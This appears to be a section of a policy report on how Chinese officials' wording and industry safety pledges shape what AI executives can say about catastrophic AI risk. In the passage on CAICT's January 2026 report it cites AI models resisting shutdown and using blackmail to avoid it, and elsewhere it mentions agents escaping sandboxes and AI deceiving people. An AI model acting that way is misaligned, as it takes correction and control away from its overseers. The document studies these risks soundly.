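Executives can similarly raise social harms by using "people-centred" language. Li Qiang used it at the 2026 summit when he said that technology must not turn people into its appendages. A year earlier, Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, had said that AI should empower ordinary people rather than remain concentrated in technology companies. Xinhua favourably mentioned his complaint about the power of large companies, which he had framed in these terms.

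Chinese executives may find the language of international cooperation the most useful for raising catastrophic risk. Suppose the head of a Chinese laboratory is worried about recursive self-improvement. If he said, "We should stop training larger models until we know how to control them," that would put him on Amodei's side of the September dispute. He could express the same fear by saying, "AI must always remain under human control, and China and the United States should discuss self-improving systems." The call for human control would repeat words that La Opinión quotes from Xi, and even the China Daily editorial that ridiculed a slowdown supported cooperation between the two countries where neither could manage the consequences alone.

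Gao Wen, a government adviser who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen, took a middle position in December 2026. He rejected a general slowdown but said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. A company head who used similar wording could ask for limits on some of the systems that worry Amodei without appearing to agree with him.

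Safer wording conveys less. A promise to keep AI under human control names no model and commits the company to nothing, so listeners can't tell whether the executive is afraid or just being polite. Safer wording also protects speakers best when officials already share their concern. Lao's 2022 appeal to the judicial authorities was about as respectful as public criticism can be, but she was asking the state to restrain itself, and the wording did not protect her.

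## How official statements changed what is safe to say

An executive who says that AI must always remain under human control is repeating official wording. Such a phrase is called a *tifa* (提法), or official formulation, a set phrase from a Party leader or document that others can repeat at low risk. Between 2023 and 2026, officials adopted phrases for more and more of the dangers that worry American executives. In September 2026, they added a phrase for recursive self-improvement in the same week that they condemned the American proposal to slow down.

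### How a phrase becomes safe

When officials use a phrase, they mainly change p, the perceived chance of punishment, in the earlier inequality B > p × C. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive would gain 2 units from mentioning "loss of control", would lose 100 if punished, and sees a 5 per cent chance of punishment. The expected loss is 5, so the executive stays quiet. If Xi Jinping then uses the phrase in a speech, the executive might lower the estimate to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls to 1, and speaking becomes worthwhile.

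An official denunciation makes speaking riskier. If the Foreign Ministry condemns a proposal, an executive might now see a 10 per cent chance of punishment for supporting it. If punishment counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10, which would silence even someone who values speaking at 5.

A founder can safely repeat Xi's phrases because an official who punished him for it would have to explain what was wrong with Xi's words. The protection doesn't extend much further. A founder can say that AI must be controllable, but if he adds that a particular approved model is not, he starts to criticize the people who approved it.

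Companies can also gain by using official language. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, she describes the speeches there as policy guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. But official approval does not cause an executive to worry about AI. If the executive in the example above valued speaking at only half a unit, an expected loss of 1 would still outweigh that benefit.

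### From general promises to a named danger

Chinese leaders promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" for years before they talked about it escaping control. Carnegie Endowment (2024) concludes from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's sovereignty over the technology, not the behaviour of the systems.

China's diplomats were among the first officials to use more vivid language. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research group that wants international limits on the most advanced AI, quotes him in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

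That October the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the passages MIRI selects, the ministry encourages "the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks" and supports talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. In November, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration calls for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and describes many of the risks as "inherently international in nature". An executive could now call for international cooperation on AI safety and cite a declaration the government had signed.

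The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum in July 2024. According to an Economist article that MIRI quotes, the official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for the first time for AI safety to be monitored. The Economist took this as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humanity. That may be right, but *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and could have referred to political security here.

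Two months later, the standards committee associated with the CAC published the first AI Safety Governance Framework (TC260, 2024), which applied mainly to private companies. The framework says that one cannot rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. From then on, a Chinese executive could describe one of the worst outcomes that American executives fear and cite a government committee as the source.

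### The 2025 texts

In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and that AI could become a "Pandora's Box". His warning resembles the argument for slowing AI development, whose advocates also fear a reckless race. But Ding blamed competition between countries and proposed rules agreed through the United Nations, without suggesting that Chinese laboratories should do less.

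Xi's instructions that spring put less emphasis on safety than on development. In an order that Cowhig links to an April 2025 government page, he told officials to advance AI research, industry and applications, to "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation", and to keep the initiative in both development and governance. Premier Li Qiang recalled in a July speech, reported by Geopolitechs, that Xi had said in Shanghai that April that AI was on the verge of explosive growth. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published alongside Li's speech, called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework".

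The second version of the framework, published on 15 September 2025, made the 2024 scenario more dramatic. AI might now undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" before acquiring resources and copying itself, and could end up "competing with humanity for control", as translated in a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The Journal credits the 2025 version with spelling out the threat, but most of the passage was already in the 2024 version.

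The more important addition for executives may have been a short principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", because it is much easier to put in a speech than a paragraph about self-aware machines. A new appendix placed loss of control first among the principles for trustworthy AI and stated that humans should keep final authority over decisions.

Experts then explained the principle in stronger language than the drafters had used. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes two of them. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a professor in Beijing, said it had to guard against runaway risks to human survival. By late 2025, an executive could talk about human survival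 and cite a commentary on the website of the company's main regulator.

The second framework also said far more about work. The first had mentioned employment only briefly and ambiguously. As Sheehan and Singer show, the second warned that AI was reducing the value of labour and causing a significant fall in demand for traditional workers.

### Xi's speech and the third framework

In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. A company could now discuss loss of control as an engineering problem that its regulators wanted it to solve, without mentioning human extinction.

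Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July. He called on countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to ensure it is "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in DigiChina's collection that he also explicitly mentioned "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). He had used the term in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading political body, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati knows of no earlier time he applied it specifically to AI.

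The ministry's English summary omits the phrase "loss of control", the most useful in the speech. Foreign readers who relied on the summary would have missed it, but Chinese executives would have had the original.

Xi then said that countries should also "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the Wall Street Journal read as a veiled criticism of American restrictions on chip exports. His speech therefore gave executives a model for discussing AI risk, in which they could call for human control while also objecting to American restrictions on China.

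On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, and attack real systems outside. The third version of the framework followed on 14 September. It said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and that whether its speed and direction might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times. It also said that AI was increasingly able to deceive people. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also cited recursive self-improvement as a reason for greater caution.

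### What officials denounced

Chinese officials and state newspapers responded to Amodei's proposal the weekend he published it and the following Monday. On 13 September, a Global Times editorial accused Anthropic of wanting to curb China's development through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". China Daily compared the planned coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

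On the Monday, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. It is unclear whether he was condemning fear of China or fear of AI. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a reporter had asked him about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security, so he may have been objecting to fear of China. But two days before that article, the same newspaper had described his words as a response to the "slow down" narrative, which makes them sound like criticism of fear of AI.

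An executive who reads the remark the first way can keep discussing loss of control, but one who reads it the second way might hesitate, because it is hard to describe AI escaping human control without frightening people. Silence is safe under either reading, so a cautious executive can choose it without knowing which is right.

The editorials better support the first reading. The Global Times argued against Amodei's plan on the grounds that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". In a later investigation, the newspaper conceded that legitimate safety concerns required global discussion, then questioned Anthropic's motives, pointing to the company's planned share offering and enormous purchases of computing power.

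State media were also hostile to Americans who opposed a slowdown. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought Johnson and Amodei both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". On this account, calling for a slowdown was an American tactic in a contest with China, whatever its supporters believed about AI.

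Chinese executives would find it much harder to support pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development, than a technical safety measure. Yet Beijing has itself slowed AI companies down. In 2023 Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. CNA also reports that China relies on outside testing, state-backed standards and security assessments, although it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has. An executive could therefore safely support a delay ordered by the CAC or stricter testing under Chinese rules. An executive who supported an American company's call for both countries to slow down would not have that official backing, even if the practical result were similar.

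### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to write about AI dangers that weekend, and he approached them very differently from Amodei. Chen runs China's intelligence service and secret police. His essay appeared on 13 September in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. Bloomberg found no sign that he had coordinated the timing with the American debate, and he did not mention the calls for a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

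Chen listed six main risks. The first was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and turn people against one another, which he said was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). On cyberattacks, he called two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also warned about espionage, military competition, and countries that use a lead in AI to monopolise standards and build closed systems.

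Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction. He mainly fears what people might do with AI, especially to the Party. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan gives the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made.

Chen still wanted AI to advance quickly. In Cowhig's translation, he calls innovation the primary driving force and security the "baseline requirement", meaning a condition that development must meet, not a reason to postpone it. An executive who followed his example would talk about deepfakes, foreign hackers and the need for Chinese chips.

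The essay may have been partly a message to executives. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing was telling Chinese technology companies as well as foreign rivals that it would never trade data sovereignty and political security for international safety agreements. Later that month, Khanna asked three Chinese chief executives whether they would accept independent inspections under a treaty. If Gao is right, an executive who agreed would have been offering something the minister of state security had just ruled out.

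Within a few days, officials had named loss of control as a danger in a series of documents and attacked pacing as an American strategy. This suggests that by mid-September it had become easier to mention loss of control and harder to endorse pacing, the best-known remedy.

### Who spoke first

If official wording frees executives to speak, they should say more about a danger after officials name it than before. The table compares the dates of official and company statements on themes that a company's leader or representative is known to have addressed. It also includes one theme that none is known to have addressed.

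| Danger | Official wording | Company statement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI competing with humans for control | first framework, September 2024 | no plain warning known | no comparison possible |
| Large-scale job loss | second framework, 15 September 2025 | Chen Deli of DeepSeek, 7 November 2025 | officials, by 53 days |
| Agents that exceed their limits | agent policy, May 2026 | Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, July 2026 | officials |
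| Cyberattacks with models such as Mythos | Chen Yixin's essay, 13 September 2026 | Zhou Hongyi of 360, June 2026 | the executive, by at least 80 days |
| Recursive self-improvement | third framework, 14 September 2026 | Tang Jie of Z.ai, July 2026 (to employees) | the executive |
| Recursive self-improvement | third framework, 14 September 2026 | Eddie Wu of Alibaba, 22 September 2026 (as an achievement) | officials, by eight days |

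Chen Deli's warning fits the prediction best. He spoke at Wuzhen less than eight weeks after the second framework gave more space to job losses, but he used his own imagery instead of the framework's language about capital and labour. The framework may have made DeepSeek more comfortable with the subject, or Chen may simply have said what he thought when asked about AI's future.

Fu Hongyu of Alibaba spoke about escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, about two months after the agent policy. The remarks also followed the incident itself, which would have been news in any country. Wang Lihong of the CAC did not warn about models escaping from sandboxes until 1 September, so Fu addressed that danger before the regulator did. When an incident alarms companies and officials at the same time, the order of their statements can't show that one caused the other.

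Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, spoke about Mythos before Chen Yixin published his essay. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that by 25 June Zhou had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not leave such a weapon in American hands alone. The Wall Street Journal reports that Beijing had reacted to Mythos with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, so Zhou may have known that officials would agree with him. He also had a commercial reason to speak early, because he sells protection from cyberattacks.

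Remarks by Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie are a reason to doubt that executives depend on official wording at all. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI that can improve itself. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI systems reach their decisions. Officials did not add recursive self-improvement to the framework until September, so Tang connected it with an extraordinary safety effort before they named it as a danger. However, he was talking to his staff, and the report does not quote him describing a catastrophe. It also doesn't give the exact date, so he could have spoken before or after Xi's speech.

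Eddie Wu boasted about self-improvement eight days after the official warning, which doesn't seem to have changed how he presented the subject. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a paper by Chinese researchers on how self-improving systems could cut the cost of developing AI. The paper, published on 10 September, four days before the third framework appeared, divides such systems into five levels according to how far each directs its own development. Like Wu, the researchers discussed self-improvement mainly as a way to make progress.

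The 2024 row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that official wording leads executives to speak. The authorities described AI competing with humans for control in 2024 and strengthened the passage in 2025, and Xi spoke of loss of control in 2026. Yet no sitting head of a leading Chinese developer is known to have given a plain public warning about this risk in those two years. This is weak evidence that fear of the subject was not the main obstacle, since if it had been, two years of official encouragement should probably have produced at least one prominent example.

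Executives may have stayed quiet after it became safer to speak because they had little to say. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed distant while they were still months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Alternatively, the official texts may have made such talk acceptable mainly from officials and experts. A founder might think that a standards committee can describe machines seeking power without alarming anyone, but that the same words from the maker of a popular chatbot would make headlines.

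Companies may also have influenced the official wording. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second framework, so someone at those companies could have raised a danger privately before it appeared in the published text. Executives who mentioned that danger publicly after publication would then seem to be following the official position, even though their own staff had helped to write it.

No head of a leading Chinese developer is known to have supported an AI slowdown, either before September 2026 or after the denunciation. The editorials therefore can't have caused the earlier silence, though they probably made it harder for executives to support a slowdown afterward. Three days after Guo spoke, Eric Xu of Huawei suggested speeding up, which fits the official line but also suits a company that sells AI chips. The clearest example of someone adopting the new limits is the government adviser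 Gao Wen, who called that December for narrow restrictions instead of a general slowdown.

### Diplomacy, political control or real concern

Official warnings may be weak evidence of what Beijing fears, since it also has diplomatic reasons to issue them. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan were addressed largely to foreign governments. Xi spoke in July 2026 at the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which China hopes to lead developing countries on AI. China also had good reason to sound responsible because it was preparing for talks with the United States. The two countries' presidents had agreed in May to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

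Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese officials treated the dangers of foundation models as distant while China's own models lagged behind. Now that those models have nearly caught up, she argues, China has more to gain from showing that it shares foreign concerns. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models.

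Warnings about control may also serve the Party at home. Arcesati says "controllable" has meant political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, depending on the speaker. She is not sure that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. She thinks talk of "inherent" risks could be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she also mentions possible limits on access to Chinese open-source models, which might come from fear of misaligned AI or from a wish to keep know-how in China.

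Sheehan and Singer make the best case that official concern about AI risk is real, at least among the experts who write the texts. The authorities released the second framework during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. At the United Nations meetings a week later, they instead promoted a vaguer plan for spreading AI. The first framework had already led to domestic technical standards, and ten days after the second appeared, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The government would not need to give its own engineers this work if it only wanted to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge contrary evidence, such as the official English translations, and they think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

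Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. MIRI goes further and reads the official statements as showing a consistent willingness to cooperate. MIRI wants an agreement, and its memo collects encouraging quotations, so the memo is useful for checking the wording of the statements but much less useful for judging their sincerity.

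These motives can coexist. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Even a security official who cared only about keeping the Party in power would have a reason to prevent that.

An executive can safely use an official phrase even if the officials who wrote it were insincere, but the officials' motives may affect where it offers protection. If Beijing talks about loss of control mainly for diplomatic reasons, the phrase will be safest at international conferences and less useful in an argument with the CAC about whether a model is ready. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. If it takes effect, developers will have to show regulators how they would stop a misbehaving agent, which they could do without their chief executives ever mentioning the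 danger in public.

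## Joint industry safety pledges

A chief executive who prefers not to discuss the dangers of AI can let the company sign a statement about them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

### Why a joint pledge is safer than a warning

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, released the commitments. A think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted them, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. An executive whose company signs is therefore agreeing with wording that a government body chose. If another agency disliked a clause, CAICT would probably have to answer for it first.

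Companies signed the pledge, and the list of signatories from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), another English name for the AIIA, has entries such as "Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd." but no personal names. Regulators knew whom to summon after Jack Ma's speech, but the pledge has no individual author. Two of the signatories, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, are state-owned, so officials could hardly punish companies for signing without punishing state companies too.

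An official sponsor and many co-signatories both reduce p, the perceived chance of punishment in the earlier inequality, B > p × C. In the earlier example, an executive who spoke alone faced an expected loss of 5 units. If signing a ministry-backed text carried only a 0.1 per cent chance (also an invented figure) of the same 100-unit penalty, the expected loss would be 0.1 units, and any benefit above that would make signing worthwhile.

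Signing a safety pledge may benefit a company in ways unrelated to catastrophe. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that AIIA working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might sign because it expected the new pledge to turn into rules and wanted some influence over them.

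### The six commitments

Under the first commitment, each company sets up a safety team, names a leader responsible for it and manages risk throughout a model's development and use. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines", deciding for itself what is realistic, and takes suitable precautions when it releases open-source models.

The second commitment is to red-team models before releasing or updating them, which means having experts attack a model to find how it fails. For large models, signatories give priority to testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. They do not promise to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

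The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to check for poisoned training data, encrypt business data, restrict access to users' files, run penetration tests and prepare for security incidents. Most of these measures could also apply to companies outside AI, such as banks.

In the fifth pledge, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. They don't promise to publish test results.

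The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Signatories agree only to study "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to share their findings. "Uncontrollable elements" could refer to loss of control over AI, but it could also mean a malfunction such as a robot arm moving the wrong way.

The text does not specify a level of risk at which a company would withhold a model. It does not name an outside examiner or set a penalty for breaking a promise.

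### Stopping development under the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, sixteen companies, most of them Western, had accepted stricter terms at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu is the only Chinese company listed in the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
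| Red-teaming | dedicated experts test models before release or update | internal and external teams look for "severe and novel threats" |
| Disclosure | capabilities, limitations and potential risks | similar, plus a published safety framework |
| Unacceptable risk | companies set "realistic" baselines | companies set thresholds, give examples and monitor how close a model comes |
| Stopping | no commitment | no development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold |
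| Outside scrutiny | "oversight of all stakeholders", without details | companies explain what part governments, academics and others play |

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model gives a novice usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and no safeguard reliably prevents it. Under the Chinese pledge, the company would have met its red-teaming commitment and could release the model with a note about the risk, if the law allowed. A Seoul signatory that had set a threshold for biological weapons would have to withhold the model and, in the extreme, stop developing it. However, Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds, so a company that wanted an easy promise could set them high.

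Singer notes that some wording is identical in the two texts and thinks the Chinese pledge drew directly on the Seoul commitments. He suggests that China's drafters left out red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after the damage done by its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He observes that China tends to launch its own version of a foreign idea before joining the international one, which gives the idea Chinese roots. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doesn't think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest, and some may have preferred to wait for a Chinese sponsor.

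Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, followed Zhipu in joining the Seoul commitments in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). All three had also signed the Chinese pledge. They have therefore promised, on paper, to stop work on a model in extreme circumstances, which is closer to endorsing a halt than anything their leaders are known to have said publicly. Each company would stop only its own dangerous model, whereas Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together. Officials are not known to have penalised any of the three for signing, and Zhipu later listed its shares in Hong Kong. The Chinese government had signed the declaration at the previous summit, at Bletchley, so the companies were joining a process it had already accepted.

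The promise has had little practical force. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments. They also called compliance patchy elsewhere, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes implementation of companies' frameworks as mixed. If a company has never published its thresholds, outsiders can't check whether it has crossed them.

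### The revision of July 2025

CAICT led a revision of the Chinese pledge and launched the new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The first five commitments are unchanged, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference by the AI safety group Concordia AI. A new seventh commitment covers international exchanges about safety, public education and skills training.

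The sixth commitment changed most. In the Chinese and English texts reposted by Secrss (2025), signatories now commit to assessing the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and preventing it in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia saw slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, though it noted that the drafters had not defined the risks. Concordia's reading is fair for misuse, but the revision also removed "uncontrollable elements", the only words in the original that suggested loss of control. Less than two months later, experts working under the CAC's guidance made "preventing loss of control" a principle of their own framework. The pledge therefore became less explicit about this danger while official language was becoming more explicit. CAICT gave no public reason for the deletion, and the drafters may only have wanted a shorter clause.

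It is unclear whether the companies accepted the new wording. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader objected in a comment below their article that no company had yet signed the revised text, which set out future work, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original pledge. The text gives this objection some support, because members of a research network "solemnly launch" the revised commitments, and CAICT said it would work with signatory companies to put them into practice. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had turned against the pledge.

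Five companies joined the original seventeen by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, the latest known total. Moonshot is not on either list. Of the three companies that Ro Khanna later wrote to, only DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed.

CAICT also began asking signatories what they had done. It reports that 18 companies responded in July 2025, and that it published 43 examples covering safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia found the disclosures "relatively generic" and learned little from them about any individual company. CAICT suggests that trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties could in future help ensure that disclosures are true, which implies that nobody was routinely checking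 them.

Some companies took further steps in 2026. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October, it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's curbs on cyber offence in Kimi. ByteDance's new department fits the first commitment, which its cloud subsidiary had signed almost two years earlier. Moonshot had not signed a pledge, so the list of signatories is not a reliable guide to which companies take precautions.

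### Research bodies that speak instead

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the research network behind the revised pledge, was launched in Paris in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main job as representing China abroad and advising the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. An official from China's economic planning agency has confirmed that it has government support, but in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget.

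CnAISDA's founding document calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". CnAISDA's members are universities, government-backed research centres and institutes under the industry ministry, so the heads of AI companies do not speak through it directly. They are indirectly connected to it through Yu Xiaohui, who runs CAICT and is also secretary-general of the AIIA, the industry alliance. At the Shanghai meeting, Yu warned in front of foreign guests that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no company in the alliance had to raise that catastrophic risk itself.

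Companies also contribute to official documents without putting their names to particular claims. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their help with its January 2026 report. Its researchers describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 per cent of tests. All the models they name as resisting or deceiving people are American. They also write that AI may one day exceed human intelligence, and that its conduct might then conflict with basic human interests. Staff at the three companies may agree with all these claims, or may have helped only with the chapters on finance and telecommunications.

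Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, went much further than the industry pledge. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as guidance for any developer of general-purpose models. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for risks that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research without human control, deception and self-replication. In an accompanying study, researchers tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for signs that they had crossed these limits.

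The laboratory thus supplied the thresholds that the companies had left out, but companies do not sign its framework and need not follow it. Concordia has since monitored frontier models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. Outside evaluators can publish such findings without any chief executive having to say that a company's product is dangerous.

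### Converging or imagined concern

Western analysts disagree about how much these texts have in common with Western ideas of AI safety. By Colville's account, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns, especially existential risk, within the ambiguous term *anquan*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville disagrees, and uses the AIIA pledge as his main example of an "imagined convergence", because the Party's meaning of *anquan* puts political security first.

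Sheehan, Singer, and Elmgren and colleagues are partly arguing about different things. Sheehan's evidence comes from government policy. Elmgren and colleagues cite Clark's observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for similar risks to British and American testers, with similar methods. The laboratory also used software from the British government's AI safety institute. Only Singer claims a consensus among companies, and that claim can be checked against the pledge.

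| Part of the pledge | Catastrophic reading | Political reading |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (second) | possible, but no catastrophic danger named | possible, because regulators require similar tests of political content |
| Data and infrastructure (third and fourth) | weak | weak |
| "Uncontrollable elements" (sixth, 2024) | fairly good | weak |
| Abuse in "high-risk scenarios" (sixth, 2025) | fairly good | possible, because the scenarios are undefined |

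None of the commitments mentions socialist values, national unity or the Party's rule. The Chinese text of the third commitment uses the phrase *feifa shuchu* (非法输出, "illegal output") in a sentence about models leaking trade secrets and private data, though the phrase could be mistaken for a reference to banned political content. Most of the pledge concerns reliability and ordinary computer security, which neither side in the dispute has in mind. The text alone gives little support to either side.

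The pledge's context gives Colville better evidence than its text. The CAC's content standard, with its monthly political test questions, had been in preparation since February 2024, so companies knew about it when they promised in December to red-team their models. A company could report the same tests as meeting both the standard and the pledge.

CAICT's later report also supports him. In its account of industry testing, it cites the AIIA's benchmark as the example of work on content safety, but its examples of work on dangerous capabilities are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. Similarly, on the limits companies set for themselves, it cites Alibaba for compliance with privacy, content and intellectual property rules, and OpenAI for frontier risk. However, the AIIA's revised benchmark includes a "frontier" category, so the AIIA's definition of safety covers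 more than content.

Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's Qwen suggested some but added official language about national unity. This shows that the companies apply political controls, but the same safety teams could also be testing for dangerous AI.

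The translation may have encouraged Western readers to see more agreement than there was. The preamble to the revised Chinese text says that promises of self-discipline are essential for winning *shehui xinren* (社会信任), the trust of society, which the English version translates as "the trust of the international community". The English title also changed from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments", although the Chinese word remained *anquan*. Foreigners were clearly part of the intended audience, and the official English wording does not reliably show what Chinese signatories thought they were promising.

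### What a signature shows about a chief executive

A company's signature on a pledge is very weak evidence of whether its chief executive fears catastrophe, because almost any chief executive could have approved it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 100 chief executives privately worry about catastrophic AI risk. If 27 of them sign a pledge and so do 56 of the 70 who are unconcerned, learning that an executive signed raises the probability that they are worried from 30 per cent to only about 33 per cent (27 of 83). If three of the worried executives and one of the unconcerned ones gave a personal warning, 75 per cent of those who spoke would be worried.

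The published texts do not record who decided to sign for each company. A government-relations manager could have handled it, and the chief executive may not have read the pledge. Moonshot did not sign and faced no known penalty, so signing wasn't compulsory in practice, but a company that stayed out might still have wondered whether the ministry had noticed.

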